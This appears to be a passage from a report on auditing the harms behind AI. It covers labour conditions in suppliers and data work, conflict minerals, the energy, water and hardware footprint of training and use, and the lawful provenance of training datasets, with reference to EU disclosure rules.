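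The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories there, but the codes they used did not cover the building's structure. Workers had seen cracks the day before, and managers ordered them back to their machines. More careful auditors would have helped in Karachi, where they missed a danger that their standard covered, but not at Rana Plaza, where the workers needed the power to refuse to go in.

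*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had been to the factory before, if they had less training or experience, if the team was all male, and if the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. The auditors were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of factories they visited. But the result on payment fits the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly when they were paid centrally and chosen at random. The model company could apply these findings cheaply by paying for inspections itself, changing the inspectors regularly and including women on the team.

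Inspection alone often achieves little, even when the auditors are competent. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Qin and Brause studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Conditions improved somewhat at some suppliers and stagnated or got worse at many others. They improved more where Nike also helped suppliers address the causes of the problems, such as poor work scheduling. This probably applies to data firms too, since unpaid waiting and sudden overtime both depend on when the client sends tasks.

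The best example of successful inspection came after Rana Plaza. More than 200 clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement with trade unions that covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. The brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration. By 2018 the factories had fixed more than 80 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Accord's own figures. Workers' stress is harder to check than fire doors and concrete columns, but most of the Accord's terms would work just as well for data firms.

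*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), by the economist Laura Boudreau, reports an experiment with foreign buyers and 84 Bangladeshi garment factories. The buyers enforced a local law on safety committees of workers and managers in a randomly chosen group of factories first. Those factories complied more with the law and became slightly safer, with no sign that wages or employment suffered. The gains came mainly from factories that were already better managed, so a badly run labelling firm might need more than an order to set up a committee.

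### Cobalt and conflict minerals

Thomas and colleagues report that over 70 per cent of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and cite an estimate that more than 40,000 of the workers are children. The estimate goes back to a 2014 UNICEF figure for all mines in the south of the country, not only cobalt mines. Still, child labour in small-scale cobalt mining is well documented.

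Most cobalt goes into batteries, above all for vehicles and phones. AI uses some in chips and in the backup batteries of data centres, but an auditor can rarely follow it from the mine to those uses. Suppose a refinery buys 900 tonnes of cobalt from industrial mines and 100 tonnes from traders who deal with people digging by hand, and processes it all together. As with the mixed data labels in the earlier example, the refinery knows that a tenth of what it bought came from the traders, but nobody can tell where a particular refined tonne came from, because refined cobalt is chemically the same whoever dug it up.

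Auditors therefore concentrate on smelters and refineries, which are far fewer than mines and still have records of what they bought. An AI company can ask whether every refinery in its supply chain has passed such an audit. But it can't honestly claim its chips are free of child labour unless someone kept the material separate all the way from the mine.

The United States has tried to solve a similar problem through disclosure. Under a 2010 law, listed companies must investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products come from Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. AI servers contain all four metals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a sample of the companies' first reports, from 2014. It estimated that 94 per cent of the companies had traced the source and handling of their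 minerals with some care, but 67 per cent could not determine whether the minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

In 2024 the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small gold mines. Gold is valuable, easy to smuggle and hard to trace, so armed groups may have turned to it as other minerals came under scrutiny. The companies' reports could be accurate without making anyone safer. The law also does not cover cobalt.

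Technology companies still do little about forced labour in their supply chains. Computer Weekly's *Tech sector still failing to rid supply chains of forced labour* reports on a 2025 benchmark by the project KnowTheChain, in which 45 large technology firms scored an average of 20 out of 100 for their efforts against forced labour. Only Hewlett Packard, Samsung and Cisco scored over 50. The scores measure policies and practices, not how much forced labour there is, but they suggest that few of the companies could answer an auditor's questions.

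### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end it. Legislators agreed in December 2025 to narrow the directive. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers companies from outside the EU if their annual turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Companies must comply from July 2029.

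A covered company first uses reasonably available information to work out where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigates those areas in depth. It must have a complaints procedure and can use outside auditors, but it remains responsible. Regulators will be able to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The amendment dropped a planned EU-wide rule on when companies owe damages, so injured workers will have to rely on national law, which can seriously hinder their claims. After the Karachi fire, survivors and relatives sued KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's output. A German court dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had expired.

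Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta easily exceed the directive's threshold for turnover in the EU. A specialist AI company from the United States would be covered once its EU sales passed €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employed. A European one with 1,000 staff would be exempt, however high its sales. The directive defines a supply chain to include the extraction of raw materials and the development of a product or service, so it should cover both mines and data work. The rights it protects include an adequate living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed, a stricter test than the minimum wage that many data firms cite.

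Most data contractors are too small to have these duties. Appen's revenue in 2024 was about $234 million worldwide, and Tinkogroup has about 55 workers. A few of the largest outsourcing groups, such as the French company Teleperformance, are well above both thresholds. Whether the directive protects workers at the smaller firms will depend on the client. If the model company in the hiring example sells €1.6 billion worth of services in the EU, it will have to consider whether the people who label violent text for it are at serious risk, but if it sells €1.4 billion, it can leave that question to the contractor.

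## Can the energy, water and materials behind AI be measured and checked?

Electricity use is easier to audit than working conditions because a meter records it and the audit doesn't depend on workers trusting the auditor. Working out how much of a data centre's electricity went into one model is harder, and measuring the water and hardware used is harder still.

### One training run

An assessor can calculate the energy for a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their average power, the hours they ran and the data centre's overhead. The overhead is the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. An overhead of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other uses add 20 per cent to the electricity the computers use.

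Suppose the model company in the hiring example trains its language model on 10,000 chips for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Each chip draws 1 kilowatt on average, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

10,000 chips × 1 kW × 2,000 hours × 1.2 = 24,000,000 kWh, or 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The assessor calculates the emissions by multiplying this energy by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the amount of greenhouse gases emitted per kilowatt-hour. At 500 grams per kWh, the run causes 12,000 tonnes of emissions.

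An auditor with access could check these numbers against job logs, equipment records and electricity bills. An outsider has to guess some of them. Google reports an average overhead of 1.09 for its data centres, while Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a set of outside estimates, assumes 1.45 for an average American data centre. That difference alone raises the estimate from 21.8 GWh to 29 GWh.

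The company's choice of what to count can matter more. Developers run many experiments, and abandon some training runs, before they produce the model they release. If the model company used twice as much electricity on these as on the final run, developing the model took 72 GWh, and a figure for the final run alone would leave out two-thirds of that. Equipment also uses power while idle. Sasha Luccioni and co-authors studied BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, and attributed about 25 tonnes of emissions to the electricity used for training. Idle equipment and hardware manufacturing brought the total to about 50 tonnes. Tubaro cites this work against a hopeful forecast by Google scientists, who had looked only at training.

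### The grid and the accounting method

The next table keeps the run at 24 GWh and changes only the carbon intensity.

| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Emissions from the run |
|---|---|---|
| A grid that runs mostly on nuclear or hydroelectric power | 50 | 1,200 tonnes |
| Google's 2024 average, counting its clean-energy purchases | 94 | 2,256 tonnes |
| Google's 2024 average, ignoring those purchases | 345 | 8,280 tonnes |
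| The grid in the example | 500 | 12,000 tonnes |
| Gas generators at the data centre | 640 | 15,360 tonnes |

The two Google rows describe the same electricity under different accounting methods. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains both. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean energy it has bought, even if other power stations supplied its computers at the time. The choice of method changes Google's figure by a factor of 3.7.

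Whether the credit is deserved depends on what the purchase achieved. If the model company trains at night on gas power and buys certificates from a solar farm that was already selling all its output, its market-based emissions fall but actual emissions don't. If it signs a ten-year contract that lets a developer build a new wind farm, the credit is much easier to defend. An auditor can confirm who owns a certificate, but can't easily tell whether the wind farm would have been built without the contract. Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that the current rules on "green" electricity do little to speed up the move away from fossil fuels.

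Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of rules for counting emissions, companies that buy clean energy in this way should report both figures. If a company also published how many kilowatt-hours it used and where, readers could do the calculation themselves.

### Water and hardware

Google estimates cooling water by multiplying the electricity that reaches its computers by the water its data centres consume per kilowatt-hour, which averaged 1.15 litres in 2024. At that rate, the model company's run would consume 23 million litres, enough to fill about nine Olympic swimming pools.

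Losing 23 million litres of water might go unnoticed beside a large river but could empty wells in a dry town in August, so an auditor needs to know the place and month as well as the amount. Some companies report all the water they withdraw, while others report only the part they don't return, which at Google is about 80 per cent of what it withdraws. Google's method leaves out the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity and the water that factories use to make the chips. A company can reduce its water use by cooling with air, but this often takes more electricity.

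The emissions from making a chip have to be divided among all the jobs it does over its life. Suppose making each of the 10,000 chips, with its share of the server, emits 300 kg, and each chip works for 40,000 hours. The training run takes a twentieth of that time, so its share is 150 tonnes. This adds about 1 per cent to the run's emissions on the 500-gram grid, but 12.5 per cent on the 50-gram grid. If the company replaces its chips after 10,000 hours, the run's share rises to 600 tonnes.

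The 300 kg figure is invented, and assessors have little reliable data to replace it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory of what goes into making the graphics processors used for AI. Mistral, a French developer, had to approximate the processors' impact, although it was a significant part of the total. Carbone 4, which did the study for Mistral, wants chip suppliers such as Nvidia to disclose more.

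Materials are hardest to reduce to one number, because a kilogram of gold and a kilogram of copper are not comparable. Mistral used a standard measure that weights each material by its scarcity and expresses the result in kilograms of antimony, a scarce metal. Mistral's total was 660 kg, equivalent to extracting about 280 kg of gold. The measure is useful for comparing server designs, but it doesn't cover conditions in the mines.

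### What the companies have published

Google and Mistral published the most detailed company studies in the summer of 2025. A month before Mistral's study, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two figures in a blog post for an average ChatGPT prompt. Elsworth and colleagues object that nobody can compare Altman's figures with others because he did not explain what they covered.

| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
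|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt in Gemini | 400-token response from Le Chat (roughly 300 words) | Average ChatGPT prompt |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based | Not explained |
| Making the hardware | Chips and memory | Included, but partly approximated | Not explained |
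| Training | Excluded | In a separate total | Not explained |
| Outside check | None reported | Two consultancies | None reported |

Google measured the power its machines drew while they served Gemini in May 2025. Each prompt used 0.24 Wh in total: 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for other processors and memory, and 0.02 Wh each for idle machines and data-centre overhead. When the researchers counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, as a laboratory benchmark might, they got 0.10 Wh. The wider boundary is therefore an improvement, but it still leaves out users' devices and the network outside the data centre. The study's 12 authors all worked for Google.

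Multiplying the median by the number of prompts also doesn't give total energy use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one very long one uses 50 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.74 Wh. Google chose the median because a few demanding prompts distort the average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but a total has to include the electricity those prompts use.

Mistral's emissions figure is about 35 times Google's, but much of that gap comes from accounting. With location-based accounting, Google's figure would be about 0.09 g, and Mistral's would be roughly 12 times as high. The remaining gap could come from a larger model, longer answers or counting more of the hardware, and a buyer can't tell which.

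Mistral's study had the better outside check. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed Carbone 4's work, and France's environment agency, ADEME, supported it. The study estimated Mistral Large 2's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral presents this as the footprint of training, but also says it is the total "after 18 months of usage", so readers can't tell how much of the footprint came before the model's release.

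Other large developers have disclosed less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) compares them unfavourably with ExxonMobil, which has published voluntary sustainability reports for years. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that the largest American AI companies disclose almost nothing about their emissions or climate targets.

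Outsiders have begun to estimate the energy use of models whose developers publish no energy data. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group introduced a method for this called CLEER. Its researchers ran open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 tests, then matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it. This is a reasonable way to get a range, but a model's energy use could fall well outside it if the developer uses unusual chips or has found a clever shortcut. CLEER's dashboard covers the use of models, not their training, and does not yet include water.

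### Training or use?

The share of the burden that an assessor could measure before release depends on how much electricity goes to training and how much to answering users. The 24 GWh that the model company used for training would power 100 billion prompts at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each. Users would send that many prompts in 27 years at 10 million a day, or in 100 days at a billion a day.

Growth in use can raise AI's total energy use and emissions even as efficiency improves. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell to a thirty-third of its earlier level in a year. If the number of prompts grew a hundredfold over the same period, the total energy used for prompts would still triple. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than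 in 2019, despite more efficient operations and more renewable energy.

Published estimates disagree on how AI's energy use divides between training models and running them. Google engineers found that running models took about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, with training taking the rest. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on running models for users. Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use, and both estimates are old for such a fast-growing industry, but they suggest that the split depends on the company. A developer with many users and few new models will use most of its energy to run them, while one focused on building its next model may use more for development.

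The line between development and use is also getting harder to draw. Developers now have models write practice answers, grade them and run experiments, and at the data centre this work looks like ordinary use. If work is classified by its purpose, as seems best for feedback labour, the electricity for these tasks counts as development. Only the company's job records can show how much electricity that is.

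Mistral recommends three indicators: the impact of training, the impact of each additional response, and the share of the total that comes from use. It thinks the first two could be mandatory but would let companies keep the third private. That share would help show how much of a model's footprint a check before release could address.

### Energy records under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The provider must show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but doesn't have to publish it. The separate information it must give to firms building on the model doesn't have to include energy consumption. In the hiring example, a regulator could therefore learn about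 the 24 GWh, but the tool maker and the supermarket could not.

The Act allows the European Commission to set measurement methods so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Without a common method, two honest companies could include different things in their figures. The duty doesn't cover water or chip manufacture, and providers of most open-source models are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

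Regulators can also consider training energy when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, because it roughly indicates how much computation went into the model and therefore how capable it may be. A model trained entirely on wind power could still count as risky for this reason.

### Permits for data centres

Planners can examine a data centre before anyone builds it. In an environmental impact assessment, the developer forecasts effects such as noise, water use and emissions. The public then comments, and an authority considers the findings when deciding on the project. The EU directive on these assessments does not list data centres by name, so authorities often have to decide case by case whether one needs an assessment. Separate permits can limit how much water the operator takes or how much its generators pollute.

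Permits are legally binding, and outsiders can sometimes check physical equipment themselves. In spring 2025, campaigners used aerial images to count 35 gas turbines at a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In July, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

However, a permit applies to a site, not a model. A company could train one model in three data centres, each within its limits, and no authority would add up the total. A data centre may also stand for 20 years, so planners have to judge it before anyone knows which models will run there. Schön and colleagues want life-cycle assessments to be a condition of both major infrastructure projects and model releases, with independent verification instead of self-reporting.

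In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year to a European database. The public sees only totals, so residents can't use the database to check a nearby data centre.

### Company reports and double materiality

A sustainability report covers the whole company, which must first decide which subjects are material, meaning important enough to include. Thomas and colleagues favour double materiality, which counts both effects on the company and the company's effects on others. The model company would then have to report that a drought might shut its data centre, and that nearby farmers could lose their crops if the data centre took too much water.

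The two kinds of effect can differ greatly in size. Few investors would care if the model company spent 0.1 per cent of its turnover on water, or €2 million out of €2 billion, but the residents of a dry town certainly would if that water were a third of their supply. A Microsoft guide, based on a 2022 draft of the EU's standards, describes how a company can find such subjects. The company lists possible subjects, consults the people affected, and assesses actual and potential impacts, including those of its suppliers and customers.

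The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses double materiality, but amendments agreed in December 2025 exempted most of the companies it was going to cover. It now applies to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, starting with reports on the 2027 financial year. Non-EU companies follow a year later if they have more than €450 million in EU turnover and a sufficiently large EU subsidiary or branch. These thresholds don't take electricity use into account, so an EU AI developer with 900 employees is exempt even if it uses a lot of electricity.

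An outside assurer must check the reports, but only to the level called limited assurance. The assurer states that nothing it saw suggests a serious error, which takes less work than confirming that the figures are right. Legislators dropped a plan to eventually require the stronger check.

More than one company can also report the same emissions. If a model company rents its computers, the cloud company counts the emissions from the electricity under purchased energy, and the model company counts them under its supply chain. An investor in the model company may also have to count a share. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, gives Microsoft and OpenAI as an example, and sees logistical and technical difficulties there as well as possible double counting. The overlap is deliberate, because each company can do something about the emissions, but it means that adding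 up the reports doesn't give the industry's total.

Large buyers can demand better figures from their suppliers. Microsoft's *2025 Disclosure Cycle Procurement Sustainability Data Integrity Requirements* sets out what an outside assurer must cover when checking a supplier's emissions, including those from purchased goods, transport and waste. The model company could ask its chip suppliers for similar evidence, broken down by product, to replace the invented figure of 300 kg.

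### What general reports miss

Henrik Skaug Sætra, the political theorist whose reporting protocol Thomas and colleagues recommend, read Microsoft's corporate responsibility reports for 2018 and 2019 and a separate report on its contribution to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from decent work to climate action. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*, Sætra (2021) found many accounts of good uses of AI, such as software that monitors glaciers. Microsoft did not discuss these alongside the emissions from running AI, which contribute to melting glaciers. It also described its work on detecting deepfakes without mentioning that AI is used to make them.

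These accounts may all have been accurate. The third report expressly covered Microsoft's contributions and did not try to assess the company's overall effect. But a reader who wanted to know whether AI did more good than harm would have seen only the benefits.

Sætra's remedy is a table for each goal, with benefits on one side and harms on the other. The company fills it in for individuals, for groups and businesses, and for society, and notes any effects on other goals. For decent work, Microsoft might enter the time its office software saves as a benefit and the software's use for monitoring staff as a harm. Sætra's *The AI ESG protocol* (2022) develops this into a flexible tool for evaluating and disclosing the effects of a company's AI capabilities, assets and activities. On the podcast Pondering AI, Sætra argued that careful qualitative work can fill gaps that numbers leave.

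This would have made Microsoft's omissions easier to see, but it would not have shown how many kilowatt-hours a model used. A company could also still fill the harm column with vague sentences, and Sætra concedes that greenwashing would remain possible. The study covers one company's reports from before the boom in generative AI, though Sætra looked at other large technology firms to check that Microsoft was not unusual. The approach would work best if companies included the energy calculation, replacing "training uses electricity" with "training used 24 GWh, mostly in this region".

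### What investors can do

Investors can ask for figures that the public can't, especially before they invest. A fund could refuse to lend to the model company until it discloses the energy use, water use and location of each large training run, and could make an outside check of those figures a condition of the loan. CSIRO's *Responsible AI and ESG*, a guide that the Australian science agency wrote with the fund manager Alphinity, helps shareholders assess how companies design, develop and deploy AI. It includes indicators of how well a company governs its AI and more detailed questions for closer study. Thomas and colleagues found only one comparable framework for investors in start-ups, from the venture capital firm Radical Ventures.

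Most shareholders, however, see only what companies publish, which depends partly on the definition of materiality that applies. In *Our Approach to Environmental, Social, and Governance (ESG) Reporting*, Microsoft explains that the subjects it treats as material in its sustainability reports do not directly correspond to those that are material under American securities law. A subject can therefore be prominent in a sustainability report but absent from the filing that investors can sue over. Standards written for investors can also be narrow. Sætra quotes the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board as once saying that business ethics was unlikely to be material for technology companies.

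Shareholders may also profit from cheap gas power, as they may from underpaid data work. If a shareholder sells in protest, the shares go to someone who cares less, and the company keeps running its gas turbines. Investors are therefore most useful when the harm is likely to cost the company money, such as when a water shortage could close its data centre. A limit in the water permit protects a town much better than investors do when its wells can run dry without affecting the company's profits.

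## Can assurance show that training data was lawfully and fairly obtained?

Nothing automatically records where training data came from, as a meter records the electricity a training run uses. If the developer did not keep a list of sources while collecting the data, an auditor can reconstruct only part of that list later.

### Four complaints

People who object to how a company got its training data may have any of four complaints. Evidence that addresses one may be irrelevant to another.

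| Complaint | What makes it wrong | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The company copied protected works | It had no permission, and no legal exception applied | A licence, or the facts a court needs to apply an exception |
| It used personal data | It had no lawful basis, such as consent | A record of its legal basis, its purpose and what it told people |
| It collected abusive material | Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries | A comparison with lists of known images |
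| It took things from people who never agreed | They had no say, even if the law allowed the taking | Records of consent, or an opt-out that people knew about and could use |

Suppose the model company in the hiring example uses software to collect web pages on 3 March. The software copies a pirated novel, a nurse's CV from a village clinic's website, a photograph of an abused child, and poems that a teenager posted on a public forum. In April the company abandons the project. Whether it broke the law by copying the novel and storing the CV depends on the country, but cancelling the project doesn't change the answer. The company also held an illegal photograph for a month and copied the teenager's poems without asking them.

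The nurse's position depends heavily on the country. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal information even if it is already public. California's privacy law excludes much of what people have made public themselves. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines in July 2026 confirming that the GDPR applies to collecting personal data from the web for generative AI.

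An opt-out is a weak answer to the complaint about consent, because people have to know that a dataset contains their data before they can remove it, and even then they may not succeed. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in the image dataset LAION-5B. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links.

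### Tracing sources and checking licences

Developers often build a dataset from older datasets, which other people built from web pages. An auditor therefore has to trace each part back to whoever wrote, photographed or generated it, and find out what that person allowed.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited the licences of 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for particular tasks. The auditors gathered every licence listed for a dataset in its paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers found data and code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, not just to the code. If they found several, they applied the strictest.

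The three websites listed no licence for between 69 and 72 per cent of the datasets. The auditors checked each dataset and cut this share to 31 per cent. Some of the listed licences were wrong. The creators of 432 datasets had allowed only non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think such errors mostly arose because contributors mistook the code's licence for the data's licence.

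A correct licence may not be enough, because creators can license only what they own. Someone could copy 10,000 news articles without the newspapers' permission, attach a licence that allows commercial use, and pass this check. Mahari and colleagues recorded the licences that creators reported but did not establish whether the creators had the right to grant them. They also had to make legal judgements, such as counting OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. It is disputed whether those terms bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

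These figures describe the websites in 2023, and Papers with Code has since closed. The auditors published their corrected records in a searchable tool so that developers could filter datasets by permitted use.

### Sampling

Auditors can't read billions of records, so they examine a sample. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. This gave them 12.8 million images. They used software to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers, then checked each match by hand because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

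Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimated that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 images of CVs. The dataset's creators had used software to blur faces, but it missed at least 100 million. A model that scores CVs could therefore have been trained on CVs that people posted online to find work. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool, because developers often don't disclose their training data.

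A random sample is good at finding common problems but bad at finding rare ones. Researchers confirmed 1,008 abuse images among the 5.8 billion links in LAION-5B. A random 0.1 per cent sample would contain one of these images on average and none about 36 per cent of the time, so an auditor who relied on it could easily have called the dataset clean.

### LAION-5B

Auditors search for illegal images that rare by using hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Child-protection organisations keep the hashes of abuse images they have identified, so an auditor can compare codes without looking at the pictures. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of the file, while a perceptual hash also matches a resized copy. Neither matches a photograph that no organisation has catalogued.

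LAION, a German non-profit, published the LAION-5B dataset in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the Stanford Internet Observatory's 2023 search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers went through more than 32 million entries. They concentrated on images that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe, compared these with known abuse images using a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA, and sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for confirmation. Thiel also searched for images similar to the known ones and found new candidates for outside organisations to verify.

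The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers called the confirmed number a significant undercount.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. To clean it, LAION (2024) compared the original with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations, plus a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It called 2,236 an upper limit on the links to abuse images that these organisations knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. Stanford could still be right that it had undercounted, because LAION's limit doesn't cover images that nobody had catalogued. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which could miss a resized copy of a known image.

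Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, told The Register that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that part had contained abuse images. The audit could therefore establish what was in the dataset, but not exactly which images developers had used to train a model. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford's researchers urged people who had built other datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and asked websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

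NudeNet, a set of over 700,000 images that researchers used to build nudity detectors, had the same problem as LAION-5B. In October 2025 the Canadian centre announced that it had found more than 120 images of known victims in the set. More than 250 academic works had used or cited NudeNet, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*.

### Closed models

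Outsiders could examine LAION-5B and CommonPool because anyone could download them. The largest AI companies keep their training data private, so they mostly avoid this scrutiny. A developer that publishes its data takes legal and reputational risks that a secretive one doesn't. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies may also keep their data secret because they don't want to admit that they all rely on much the same public data.

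Outsiders can sometimes learn about a model's training data from its output. Hong and colleagues cite research in which image generators reproduced training pictures almost exactly and ChatGPT revealed personal information it had memorised. A model that reproduces three pages of a novel was almost certainly trained on them. Failure to reproduce the text doesn't rule out that the novel was in the training data, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on.

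This is a practical problem for people who want to sue. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google in what became the first case about generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's top court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concluded that training a language model involves copying works, but considered the questions about training inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

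Some developers audit their own training data. In 2025, Amazon compared its data with known child sexual abuse images and removed the matches before training. It sent hundreds of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that Google and OpenAI also reported suspected material from their training data, while Anthropic searched and said it had nothing to report.

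Amazon's check probably kept illegal images out of its models, but the resulting reports were almost useless to the police. Amazon had obtained the data from outside sources and could not say where each image came from, so NCMEC had no way to trace the images. Amazon had also set its software to flag doubtful matches, which produced many false alarms. The reporting form had a single box for anything involving generative AI, which led to a misunderstanding. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that the public spent six months believing that 380,000 of these reports concerned images made by AI, when none of them did.

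### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which gives outsiders some information about closed models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably get the information.

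The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with three sections, which cover the model in general, its data sources, and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The sources include public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and text generated by other models. For scraped websites, the form asks larger companies to list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content they took. A newspaper might find its name there, though it would not learn which articles the company had copied, and the nurse would almost certainly not find the village clinic. The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe this as transparency in aggregate, not in detail.

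Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from the major developers. The number rose as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries by early December. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

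The researchers graded 64 of the summaries separately for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
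| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. None named the websites it had scraped, although the form asks for them. Website owners need the names of crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to block them, but some providers didn't give these names. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying whether they did.

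These grades assess only the documentation, so a company could earn an A for describing exactly how it had collected millions of pirated books. The graders also could not compare a closed model's summary with its data. WilmerHale notes that the Commission will not audit the content either. It can, however, punish a missing or inadequate summary, and its power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

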